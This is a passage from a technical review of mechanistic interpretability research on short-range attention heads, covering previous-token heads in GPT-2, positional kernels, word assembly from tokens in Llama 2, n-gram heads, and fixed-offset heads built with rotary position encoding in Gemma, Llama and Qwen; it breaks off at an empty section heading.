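Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found a similar dependence in a different behavior. Most heads in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 small attend heavily to the first token, which gets about 56% of their attention on average. When the researchers swapped the first two tokens' position signals after the first MLP, using the signals as transformed by that MLP, that share fell to 3.5%. Swapping the original position vectors at the same point had almost no effect.

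Their experiment doesn't involve previous-token heads. The MLP also can't explain why those heads still work with averaged position vectors. It processes each position separately, so it can't restore a difference that the averaging removed, and only attention can add new information about order.

### How L2H2 singles out the previous token

Among nearby positions, L2H2's logits rise towards later positions and continue to rise past the current token, except that the current token has a lower logit than the tokens around it. The previous token therefore doesn't have the highest logit, even though the head attends to it.

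Two steps turn this into attention to the previous token. First, the causal mask removes all later positions, which would otherwise have the highest logits. Second, L2H2 gives low logits to tokens that match the current token, including the current token itself. The previous token is then the latest one left, so it gets the most attention.

A simplified version of the helix shows why rising logits work better than a peak. Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle:

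$$p_j = (\cos \omega j,\; \sin \omega j)$$

A query of strength $A$ that points at the vector for position $i-1$ gives the logits $A\cos(\omega(j-i+1))$. These peak at position $i-1$, but a cosine is nearly flat around its peak. If one turn takes 500 positions, the neighbours' logits are only about $0.00008A$ lower. A query that points along the curve at position $i$ gives $A\sin(\omega(j-i))$, which rises by about $0.0126A$ per position, a difference 160 times as large. The larger margin matters because some token content leaks into the directions that carry position and could easily outweigh a very small difference.

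On a circle, though, the sine would be highest three quarters of a turn earlier, so the head would attend to a token 375 positions back. A component that rises steadily over the whole text can prevent this. Kamoda and colleagues found one in GPT-2's first layer by computing the attention logits from the weights, without running the model. GPT-2's queries include a learned bias vector that is the same at every position. Its product with the position part of the keys depends only on the source position and rises almost steadily through the text. Another component, which comes from comparing two position vectors, is wave-shaped.

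The steady component never compares the source position with the current one, but it can still produce a relative rule. If it rises by $s$ per position, then

$$s\,j = s\,i - s\,(i-j)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every source, so it cancels in the softmax. The second term is exactly ALiBi's distance penalty. Under a causal mask, an absolute preference for later tokens therefore becomes a preference for recent ones, and the attention pattern moves with the current token.

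The table shows L2H2's method with invented numbers. The logits rise by 1 per position, and any token that matches the current one has its logit lowered by 5. The text is long, and no other tokens match.

| Source token | Rising logits only | With lower logits for matching tokens | The same, if the previous token also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| Previous | 23% | 62% | 1% |
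| Two back | 9% | 23% | 61% |
| Three back | 3% | 8% | 22% |

The last column shows what happens at the second word of "very very". The head can't lower the logit of the current token without also lowering that of the identical token before it, so most of its attention goes to the word before the pair.

Even without repetition, the method doesn't focus very sharply on the previous token. If the head suppresses the current token completely and the logits rise by $s$ per position, the previous token gets $1 - e^{-s}$ of the attention. For it to get 99%, $s$ would have to be about 4.6.

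### How L4H11 uses the output of earlier heads

L4H11 is much sharper, and its logits have a distinct peak at the previous token instead of a dip at the current one. At least six heads in layers 1 to 3, including L2H2 and L3H3, have the dip. The 2023 study interprets L4H11 as combining the marks that these heads leave in the residual stream.

Two experiments support this. Blocking attention to the previous token in the earlier layers disrupts L4H11. Averaging the extended position vectors just before L4H11 does little damage, so the head no longer depends on a separate, precise position signal. However, these vectors come from texts that repeat a single token, and the earlier heads can't work normally on such texts.

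It remains unclear exactly what L4H11 matches. The earlier heads could record the preceding token's identity, but that record would also match other copies of the same token further back in the text, so what they write probably includes some information about position as well.

L4H11 shares the method's weakness and has difficulty finding the previous token when two identical tokens are adjacent. This is compatible with the very low variability that Vig and Belinkov measured for the same head on Wikipedia sentences. Those sentences, like most text, rarely repeat a word immediately, so a head that fails only on doubled words is hard to distinguish from one that ignores content.

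It is unclear how much sharper L4H11 is, because the study describes its measure in two incompatible ways. The scores are 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6, and 0.33 for L2H2 and L3H3. The study defines a score as the average attention at the second most favoured offset divided by the average at the most favoured one. A score of 0.33 would then mean that the previous token gets three times as much attention as the token at the second most favoured offset. But the study also says that L3H3 gives the previous token twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, which would make 0.33 the share of attention that goes to those other tokens.

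The two measures can give very different scores. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the previous token, 10% to the one before it and the rest to tokens scattered over the text would score 0.33 by the first measure and 0.70 by the second. Both put L4H11 far ahead of the other heads, but only the second would mean that it gives 99% of its attention to the previous token. The study also found that offset 1 gets the highest average attention in 69 of the 144 heads, so a loose definition would count almost half of them as previous-token heads.

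The study tested the role of L4H11's output with another repetition prompt. The model has to repeat "ninja turtle pirate" and, after writing "ninja", predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. The researcher edited L4H11's attention so that the head copied "ninja" to the position of "pirate" instead of that of "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. This would be expected if an induction head attends to the token that L4H11 has marked as following "ninja".

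Without the doubling, the edit changed little, perhaps because earlier previous-token heads supply the same information. The result shows that L4H11's output can redirect copying, but since it comes from a single prompt and an unnaturally strong signal, it doesn't establish how much the model normally relies on this head.

On this evidence, L4H11 is a good approximation of a one-tap filter on ordinary text. It keeps the same offset as the text moves along, even with blurred position vectors. Unlike a convolution, whose offset is fixed in one layer, L4H11 needs several layers of preparation. It can also miss the previous token at the second "very" in "very very", which a convolution would treat like any other word. Most of this evidence comes from forum posts about GPT-2 small, often with plots of only one or a few texts, so it is uncertain whether larger GPT-2 models work the same way.

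### Positional kernels

Later work applied the idea of a positional kernel to GPT-2, whose attention logits have no separate position term. The method splits each key into a position part $P_j$, which belongs to the position and the head, and a content part. The positional kernel is the softmax of the query's product with the position part:

$$\kappa_{i,j} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot P_j / \sqrt{c}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{q_i \cdot P_n / \sqrt{c}}}$$

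T5 and ALiBi use the same bias for every query. A kernel in GPT-2 could change with the current token, but in practice it changes little. For queries from successive positions in a chapter of the Bible, the kernels kept roughly the same shape, and the narrow ones moved with the current position. The table lists the first-layer heads of GPT-2 small by kind of kernel.

| Positional kernel | First-layer heads | Probable use |
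|---|---|---|
| Local, with a sharp decline | L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 | Joining neighbouring tokens |
| Slow decline | L0H0, L0H1, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9, L0H10 | Summarising recent text |
| Nearly uniform | L0H5, L0H11 | Summarising or searching the whole text |

The three local heads include L0H4 and L0H7, the two heads sensitive to averaged position vectors. Kamoda and colleagues also found that the position terms for L0H7 predicted its attention at position 500 quite well. But a head's positional kernel can differ greatly from its actual attention pattern. The position terms for L0H1 did not predict its attention, which is mostly on the current token because its content term strongly favours identical tokens.

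The effective token count summarises how wide a kernel is:

$$N_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \kappa_{i,j}^2}$$

A kernel that spreads its weight evenly over $m$ tokens has a count of $m$. An ideal previous-token head has a count of 1, and ALiBi's steepest kernel in an eight-head model has a count of about 4. The position-only weights of the offset-2 head in Farrell's model give a count of about 2.3. The count measures only width, so a narrow kernel with a low count could be centred on the current token, the previous one or the one before that.

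The slowly declining kernels also resemble filters in some respects. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that six of these heads, all except L0H1, share a decline over about 50 tokens. Because they weight positions alike, their outputs add up to something like one broad kernel applied to the recent text. Some neurons in the first MLP use this sum to recognise a topic or style. One responds to British English, and its activation increases with words such as "favour" and "centre" and decreases with "favor" and "center".

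Here, attention heads help build a larger feature from nearby tokens, with weights that depend only moderately on content. But unlike a curve detector, which depends on the arrangement of its parts, this feature ignores word order. The sum is like a list of recent words with the latest ones counted more heavily.

Among the later layers, local kernels are most common in layers 2 to 4, which contain L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. The known induction heads in layer 5 have nearly uniform kernels, as expected of heads that search the whole text for a match.

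The method is less reliable in these layers. The first layer's input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the split is exact apart from the rescaling by layer normalization. By layer 2, the residual stream also contains information from other tokens and may include other kinds of position, such as which sentence the token is in. Researchers therefore have to estimate the position part by averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts, which assumes that average content is the same at every position. The first few positions clearly violate this assumption because many heads attend heavily to the start token, so the calculation leaves them out.

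The positional kernel may misrepresent previous-token heads in particular, because of how they work. L2H2 avoids the current token by comparing content, which the kernel excludes by definition. L2H2's kernel should therefore peak at the current token, even though the head mostly attends to the previous one. L4H11 depends on marks that earlier heads leave, which differ from text to text and may largely disappear in the average, so L4H11's kernel could be much broader than its actual attention.

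## 2023–2026: short-range heads that assemble words and phrases from tokens

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces, so a language model has to combine neighbouring tokens before it can use the meaning of many words. Interpretability researchers call this step detokenization. It is the function of short-range heads most similar to how InceptionV1 builds curves from smaller curves. The result is a new feature for a larger unit, which depends on which pieces are adjacent and in what order.

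### A word in three tokens

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes detokenization as a two-step process. Its example is "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention heads first bring information about "un" and "h" into the residual stream at "appiness". An MLP there then responds to the combination and adds a vector that represents the whole word.

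Two heads in the same layer could do the first step by reading at offsets 1 and 2. Previous-token heads in two successive layers could also do it by relaying information. The table shows this relay, ignoring any tokens before "un".

| Stage | Residual stream at "h" | Residual stream at "appiness" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | h | appiness |
| After the first previous-token head | h; un (one back) | appiness; h (one back) |
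| After the second previous-token head | h; un (one back) | appiness; h (one back); un (two back) |

The second head has to write its copy of "un" in its own directions, as the previous-token head does in the induction circuit. A neuron in the following MLP can then detect the whole word using the same sum and threshold as the "New York City" detector.

Kaplan and colleagues looked for assembled words in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier given only the vector at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, its accuracy was only 61%. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, so the classifier probably detects complete words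 and not just familiar sequences.

They also tested whether the model itself could use these vectors. They prompted it to repeat a word twice, but in place of the word they put the vector from the last token of a split word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

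The second step of the account also has some support. For 85% of the words, an MLP added a vector associated with the whole word to the last token in layers before the word could be read from the residual stream.

### The heads that carry the pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular components of the same model. They took words that are normally a single token and split them artificially, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They measured success by the cosine similarity, in layer 30, between the vector at the last piece and the vector at the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "err" and "or", which the model mostly fails to combine into "error".

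The higher this similarity, the more often the model made the same prediction for the split word as for the intact one. Its most likely next token was the same 78% of the time for the fifth of split words with the highest scores, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

"Poor" and "error" end in the same token, so any difference between them at that position must come from information that attention brings in. Busigin and Pinter built 6,409 such pairs, each with one successful and one failed word. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component.

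Another 6,254 pairs share their first piece, such as "fo" in "folder" and "food". Copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap in these pairs, because that output was nearly the same in both runs. Copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

Three of the 32 heads account for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24, 27 and 28 together closed 39%. The difference was almost entirely in the values at the first piece, and copying queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. So for these inputs, the heads read from the same position whatever the pieces are, and their output depends on the piece there, as with a convolutional tap.

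However, each input contained only a start token and two word fragments. A head that attends to the previous token would look the same as one that attends to any earlier word fragment, so the experiment can't establish that the three heads attend at a fixed offset.

Busigin and Pinter also scaled the output of the layer-1 MLP at the last piece. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 with the normal amount, then fell as the output was scaled further. They take this as evidence that the MLP doesn't look up words like entries in a dictionary. The argument is weak, because scaling the MLP's output should have a gradual effect however the MLP produced it. A neuron with a sharp threshold, like the one for "unhappiness", could produce the same curve.

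For words of three to six tokens, the MLP still combines the pieces at the last position, and the positions in between relay information. Going from two tokens to three adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one. A chain of only previous-token heads would need one more layer for each extra token. Some heads may therefore reach back more than one token, although the three additional layers could also accommodate a longer chain.

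The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested. Models with rotary position encoding complete the process within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, take 5 to 10. This difference fits the evidence that GPT-2 small needs several layers to locate the previous token precisely, since its sharpest previous-token head is in layer 4.

### Neurons for pairs of words

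Models also combine whole words into compounds whose meaning differs from that of the parts. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds, including "social security" and "prime factors". They studied seven models from Pythia, an openly available family of language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

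For each compound, a classifier that could use only a few neurons had to distinguish the full compound from its individual words in other contexts. For example, it had to distinguish "social security" from "social" followed by another word and from "security" after another word. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, and they behave like the "New York" detector.

On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven", presumably the beginning of "International Covenant". Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can still identify a pair by combining several neurons. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", but each also responds to different unrelated sequences, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from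 everything else in the data.

Sharing neurons in this way is useful because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, while the largest of these models has about 524,000 neurons. Only one pair can end at any given token, so detectors for different pairs rarely interfere with each other.

The weights also fit this account. Neurons in early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and the negative biases could have the same effect as subtracting 1 in the "New York" detector.

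Pythia's layer arrangement gives the first MLP only the current token, so no neuron there can detect a pair. The researchers show example neurons for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of the 1-billion-parameter model. Attention must have supplied the first word by then, but they didn't trace which heads supplied it. Busigin and Pinter traced heads but not individual neurons.

Each half of the process has good evidence, but the evidence comes from different models, and neither study follows a single word from head to neuron to larger feature. Curve detectors are much better understood in this respect, since researchers can read the whole arrangement of small curves from one grid of weights. A similar grid for one of the "social security" neurons would show overlapping fragments of many unrelated phrases.

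### Gathering recent tokens and searching for earlier ones

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. Researchers use "n-gram head" for two kinds of attention head. One kind gathers the last few tokens by their positions, as in word assembly. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the other kind, which attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last $n$ tokens.

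They trained a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer on strings from randomly generated artificial languages. In one example, the text ends in "n h", and the head in layer 5 attends to every token that came after an earlier "n h". With the indices arranged to match this description, its attention weights are

$$A_{i,j} \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{j-k} = x_{i-k+1} \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

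where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $j$ is an earlier position. The match can be five positions back or five hundred, so this isn't a fixed-offset head. It is an induction head that matches two tokens instead of one.

It still depends on fixed-offset heads. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token, and together they bring the two preceding tokens to each position, as in the relay for "unhappiness". The search in layer 5 can then compare pairs.

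Akyürek and colleagues also inserted ready-made search heads into language models with 340 million parameters, which lowered perplexity by up to 6.7%. They call these heads "static" because the model doesn't have to learn where they attend, but their attention pattern still changes with every text, unlike the fixed pattern of a convolution.

Ordinary language models appear to contain similar circuits. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tests Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on sequences of random tokens in which blocks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" repeat in random order. The token after "c" may be "a" or "b", so the model has to use earlier tokens to predict it.

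In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, head 4 of layer 13 attends to the previous token throughout, and head 8 of layer 14 spreads its attention over several preceding tokens. When the researchers disabled head 4 of layer 13, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the ones in the right kind of block.

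The disabled head must therefore pass on more than the previous token's identity. By layer 13, the vector it copies can already contain information about tokens further back. Other previous-token heads probably supply the simple record of the previous token that the induction head still used. The result comes from disabling one head and observing one other, so it doesn't show how common this arrangement is.

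### What it takes to represent n-grams

A classical n-gram language model predicts the next token from a table of probabilities for every possible sequence of the $n-1$ preceding tokens. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that a transformer can reproduce any such model exactly. The simplest construction uses a single layer with $n-1$ heads, each reading from one fixed offset. Another uses $n-1$ layers, each with one previous-token head that passes information forward one position.

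Both constructions assume hard attention, in which a head gives all its weight to the token with the highest logit. The softmax in real models can only approximate this. The final vector also has a separate coordinate for every possible sequence of preceding tokens, so a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 that uses two preceding tokens would need 2.5 billion coordinates. The Pythia models need fewer because their detectors share neurons and most pairs have no detector.

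A single head in one layer can also be enough. It records several tokens and their positions in one vector, which an MLP with $n-1$ layers then decodes. But the numbers in this construction need more digits as the text gets longer.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* also covers several offsets with a single head, but avoids this growth in digits. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) is about predicting from sequences that have already occurred in the current text, as Akyürek and colleagues' search heads do. The head in the first layer attends to the last $k$ tokens before the current one, with weights in proportion to powers of 3. For $k = 3$, it computes

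$$v_t = \frac{3\,e_{t-1} + 9\,e_{t-2} + 27\,e_{t-3}}{39}$$

where $e_t$ has a 1 in the coordinate for the token at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The most distant token gets the most weight, at 69%, followed by 23% and 8%.

If the three tokens are "New York City", the "New" coordinate is 0.69, "York" is 0.23 and "City" is 0.08. For "New York New", the "New" coordinate is 0.77 and "York" is 0.23. Every arrangement of tokens gives different numbers, so the vector preserves their order even though a single head applies the same matrix at every offset.

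This vector is harder to read than the output of separate heads. When a single head covers several offsets, a neuron with a threshold can't respond to "New York" without also responding to "New New" or "York York". The construction therefore needs a three-layer MLP. If each offset had its own head, the two-layer MLP of a standard transformer would be enough.

The MLP first isolates the most distant token, which is easy because its weight of 27 exceeds the other two weights combined. It then removes that token and adds the current one, leaving a record of the latest three tokens. A head in the second layer compares this record with the records $v_j$ at earlier positions and attends to the tokens that followed the same three-token sequence. The circuit contains both kinds of n-gram head, one that gathers tokens by position and one that searches for a match.

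The table compares what the constructions require. The last one uses $k$ preceding tokens and the others $n-1$.

| Construction | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP | Bits needed per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svete and Cotterell, one head per offset | 1 | $n-1$ | Simple | Grow with the logarithm of text length |
| Svete and Cotterell, relay | $n-1$ | 1 | Simple | Grow with the logarithm of text length |
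| Svete and Cotterell, single head | 1 | 1 | $n-1$ layers | Grow in proportion to text length |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | Three layers | Grow with the logarithm of text length, plus $k$ |

The last construction improves on earlier ones for the same task, which needed either $k$ heads in the first layer or a third layer. It requires precision, which limits how far back the head can usefully reach. With $k = 10$, the nearest token gets only 0.003% of the attention.

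Svete and Cotterell say they don't expect trained models to use their constructions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* includes an experiment in which a model with two layers and one head per layer was trained on sequences where each symbol depends on the last three. The attention weights in its first layer rise from offset 1 to offset 3 and are zero beyond that. This pattern of three unequal weights matches the construction's prediction, although the data was artificial and the model had a built-in representation of relative position. The paper's proof that training works covers only a simplified model and sequences in which each symbol depends on just the one before it.

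These alternatives complicate the search for convolutional filters in real models. A model without any head at offset 2 could still detect three-token words through a relay or a head that covers several offsets. Svete and Cotterell similarly warn that individual heads may not reveal whether a model has learned n-grams.

### Filters that change with the text

Attention in the short-range heads of trained models depends on more than position. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last token of a split word attends to the tokens before it more than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, and less in later layers.

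Kamoda and colleagues found a source of this variation in the weights of GPT-2 small. They split each attention logit in the first layer into six terms. One term compares only the content of the two tokens, and the other five involve position or the learned query bias.

The researchers calculated the content comparison for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as a possible source. For the current token "iens", head L0H7 scores " sap" highest and "Al" second. These would form the words "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it gives high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

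They also tested how well these scores predict which tokens precede which in a large collection of web text. On their measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. L0H7 scored highest of the twelve heads, at 0.88, followed by L0H11 at 0.81. L0H1, which mostly attends to copies of the current token, scored 0.40.

L0H7 also has one of the three local positional kernels in this layer, so it favours tokens that are both nearby and likely to belong with the current one. L0H11 has a nearly uniform kernel, so it would be almost as likely to attend to a matching token several sentences back as to one nearby. A preference for matching tokens is therefore not enough to make a head useful for assembling words.

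Content can have a large effect on L0H7. In the sample that Kamoda and colleagues plotted, the content term ranges from −35 to 31, or from about −4.4 to 3.9 after the usual scaling. Smaller values also matter. Suppose position alone would give the previous token half of the attention. A scaled content term of 2 would raise that share to 88%, and a term of −2 would lower it to 12%. The previous token would then contribute about seven times as much in a plausible pair as in an implausible one.

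Unlike a kernel in InceptionV1, such a head does part of the detection before any MLP, because a match between two tokens increases the attention weight. This may leave less for the MLP to compute, but the translation models with hard-coded attention did nearly as well without this effect.

The heads in Llama 2 may be closer to fixed filters, at least among word pieces. Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of words that share a first piece but differ in the current token, which could change where the heads attend. The layer-1 attention outputs still had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Busigin and Pinter also repeated their copying experiment on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The heads may attend less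 to a separate word than to a fragment, or later layers may make less use of it.

A model has to treat these cases differently somewhere, because "cat" is complete without "the", but "iens" is only part of "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues leave open how GPT-2 avoids assembling words when it doesn't need to, but another of their results suggests a partial answer. L0H7 gives higher logits to rarer source tokens regardless of the current token, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between this preference and frequency, so very common words such as "the" and "of" would contribute little to the word after them. This could only work roughly, since a rare but complete word would still contribute even if it were unrelated to the next one.

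## 2024–2026: how rotary position encoding produces a fixed offset

The sharpest previous-token head in GPT-2 small depends on computation in several earlier layers. Many newer models, including the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, replace GPT-2's added position vectors with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which acts inside every attention head. With RoPE, a head in the first layer can attend to the previous token by itself, even if that token is the same word as the current one.

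### The attention logit as a sum of waves

RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a vector in a plane. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each of these vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $r$ turns by a fixed angle $\theta_r$ per token, called its frequency, so at position 20 it has turned by $20\,\theta_r$.

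In the standard version, the frequencies range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. The fastest pair makes a full turn in a little over six tokens, and the slowest takes nearly 60,000. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs, with 32 frequencies for every factor of ten.

The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that before rotation, pair $r$ of the query has the angle $\beta_r$ and pair $r$ of the key has the angle $\gamma_r$. With the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, the angle between them after rotation is

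$$(\beta_r + i\,\theta_r) - (\gamma_r + j\,\theta_r) = \theta_r\,(i-j) + \beta_r - \gamma_r$$

The positions matter only through their difference, the offset $d = i-j$. Let $g_r$ be the product of the two lengths and $\varphi_r = \beta_r - \gamma_r$ the angle before rotation, called the phase. Adding up all the pairs gives the attention logit:

$$\ell_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_r g_r \cos(\theta_r\, d + \varphi_r)$$

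Each pair therefore contributes a wave that rises and falls with distance. The frequencies are the same for all tokens, but the heights $g_r$ and phases $\varphi_r$ depend on the query and key, and so usually on content.

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens only if the query and key point in the same direction before rotation. Researchers had commonly believed that RoPE weakens it in general, like ALiBi, which lowers every logit in proportion to distance. If the query and key are random vectors, the average logit is zero at every distance. If they start out misaligned, rotation can bring them together and make the logit higher at some nonzero distance than at distance zero, an effect that a previous-token head can use.

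### Turning the query by one step

To build such a head, Barbero and colleagues give every token the same key. The query is a copy of that key, with each pair of dimensions turned back by the angle it turns per token. This angle is 1 radian for the fastest pair and 0.1 radians for a pair with a frequency of 0.1.

RoPE then turns the query at position $i$ forward by $i$ steps and the key at position $i-1$ by $i-1$ steps. Because the query started one step behind, the two now line up exactly in every pair. The current token's key is one step ahead of the query, and the key two tokens back is one step behind it. (The formal proof turns the keys forward instead of the query back, which produces the same angles.)

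In the formula, this means setting $\varphi_r = -\theta_r$, so that the logit becomes

$$\ell_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_r g_r \cos(\theta_r\,(d-1))$$

Every wave has a peak at $d = 1$. Turning the query back by two steps would move all the peaks to offset 2, and other offsets work the same way. Longer query and key vectors increase the differences between logits, so for a text of any fixed length, the head can bring its attention on the chosen token arbitrarily close to 100%.

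The proof works even with a single pair, because a pair that rotates 1 radian per token never returns to exactly the same angle after a whole number of tokens. In practice, one pair would be useless, because after 710 tokens it has made almost exactly 113 turns, which makes offsets 1 and 711 nearly indistinguishable. To give the previous token 99 times as much attention as the token at offset 711, the head would need a logit of about 2.5 billion.

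### An example with four frequencies

Suppose a head has four pairs with frequencies 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, all with the same height and with their phases set for offset 1. The sum of the four cosines is 4 at offset 1 and about 3.54 at offsets 0 and 2. Nearly all of this difference comes from the fastest pair. The two slowest pairs barely change over one token, so they contribute almost nothing to the difference.

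At offset 7, the sum rises back to about 3.78. The fastest pair has turned 6 radians since offset 1, close to a full turn of 6.28, so its cosine is 0.96. Most of the remaining difference from 4 comes from the second pair, whose cosine has dropped to 0.83. At offset 64, both of these pairs are close to a whole number of turns, and the sum reaches 3.79.

The table shows the attention weights when 100 tokens are visible and the sum is multiplied by 10 before the softmax. It also includes a head with four fast pairs, at frequencies of 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42.

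| Offset | Sum, mostly slow pairs | Attention | Sum, four fast pairs | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.54 | 0.7% | 3.03 | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 76% | 4 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 3.54 | 0.7% | 3.03 | less than 0.1% |
| 7 | 3.78 | 9% | −1.04 | 0% |
| 45 | 2.60 | less than 0.1% | 2.80 | less than 0.1% |
| 64 | 3.79 | 10% | −0.52 | 0% |

The head with four fast pairs is much sharper because all four separate the previous token from its neighbours and, since they turn at different rates, they rarely realign. Apart from the immediate neighbours, their sum within 100 tokens is highest at offset 45, where it is still too low to matter. Longer texts contain more offsets where the pairs nearly realign, so a head needs more pairs or larger logits to stay sharp.

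The first head puts 88% of its attention on the previous token when only ten tokens are visible, and 76% when 100 are visible. RoPE makes the logit at a given offset independent of position, but the attention weight also depends on how many other tokens are visible.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues looked for such heads in Gemma 7B by measuring the lengths of the query and key arrows on ten Shakespeare quotations, since a pair with short arrows can't affect the logit much. In most layers, the longest arrows belong to slow pairs, which turn so little that their match depends mainly on content. The first and last layers use fast pairs more, most noticeably in heads 5 and 8 of the first layer, whose attention patterns are almost purely positional.

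Head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to the current one, a filter with offset 0. It is unclear what a model gains from such a head, since the residual stream already carries the current token. The researchers suggest that it may be a kind of training bug, although Gemma 7B has another such head in its last layer, and so does Llama 3.1 8B.

To compare these heads with the construction, the researchers calculated the maximum logit possible for each query and key given their lengths, which would require perfect alignment. On a short text, head 5's logits for the current token mostly reach 70% to 81% of this maximum, while head 8's logits for the previous token reach only 18% to 45%. Some misalignment is expected because head 8 has to learn a different angle for every pair, whereas head 5 only needs its queries and keys to be similar. But the gap makes the description of Gemma's construction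 as "strikingly similar" to the theoretical one more convincing for head 5 than for head 8.

Content affects head 8's logits, which range from 13.7 to 35.3 for the previous token over seven positions. But at each position, the previous token's logit is at least 10.6 higher than the current token's. If 999 other tokens had logits as low as the current token's, a margin of 10.6 would still give the previous token 97.5% of the attention. The head's attention pattern can therefore stay nearly constant even though its logits vary.

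Another head in Gemma 7B combines position with content. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, as it does from the "m" in "I'm". Otherwise, the head attends to the special token at the start of the text. When the previous token is an apostrophe, its logit is about 7, the start token's is about 2, and all others are negative.

The head uses fast pairs to detect that the apostrophe is one token back, and a slow pair to favour the start token. Before the usual scaling, the slow pair adds about 25 to the start token's logit and subtracts about 85 from those of other tokens. Its frequency is about 0.0002, so it makes only about a quarter of a turn over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens. The published vectors imply that its contribution stays positive for the start token and negative for the others over that whole range.

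This attention pattern depends on content, so it doesn't qualify as a filter, but the head's output could still be close to that of a convolutional tap. A tap at offset 1 that reads only an "apostrophe" coordinate gives a signal after an apostrophe and nothing after other tokens. The head would do the same if its value-output matrix mapped the start token to roughly zero. Barbero and colleagues didn't examine what the head copies, so this remains a possibility.

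### Fixed-offset heads in three models

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed heads more widely, examining Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. A head's score at a given offset is its average attention weight there over all positions and prompts, excluding the first four positions, which attract unusually high attention. They call a head that scores at least 0.1 at some offset "slash-dominant", because attention at a constant offset appears as a diagonal line in a plot of the weights.

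All three models have such heads with offsets between 0 and 4. For example, a head in layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B has an offset of 2. Elhage and colleagues had seen no such heads in their small models.

However, a head that scores 0.1 gives the offset only a tenth of its attention on average. This is still about 65 times what the offset would get if the head spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens, so the head does prefer that offset. But up to 90% of its attention can go to other tokens, and such a head may be much less like a single-tap filter than the positional heads in translation models, whose largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

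Cheng and colleagues then repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of random tokens. The scores were generally similar or higher, and most were more than half their values on ordinary text. Random text has no grammar or recurring phrases, so the heads' attention to neighbouring tokens can't depend on either. This is good evidence that the average preference for an offset doesn't depend on meaning, but because the scores are averages, it is weaker evidence that the attention weights ignore content at individual tokens.

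### Nearly identical queries and keys

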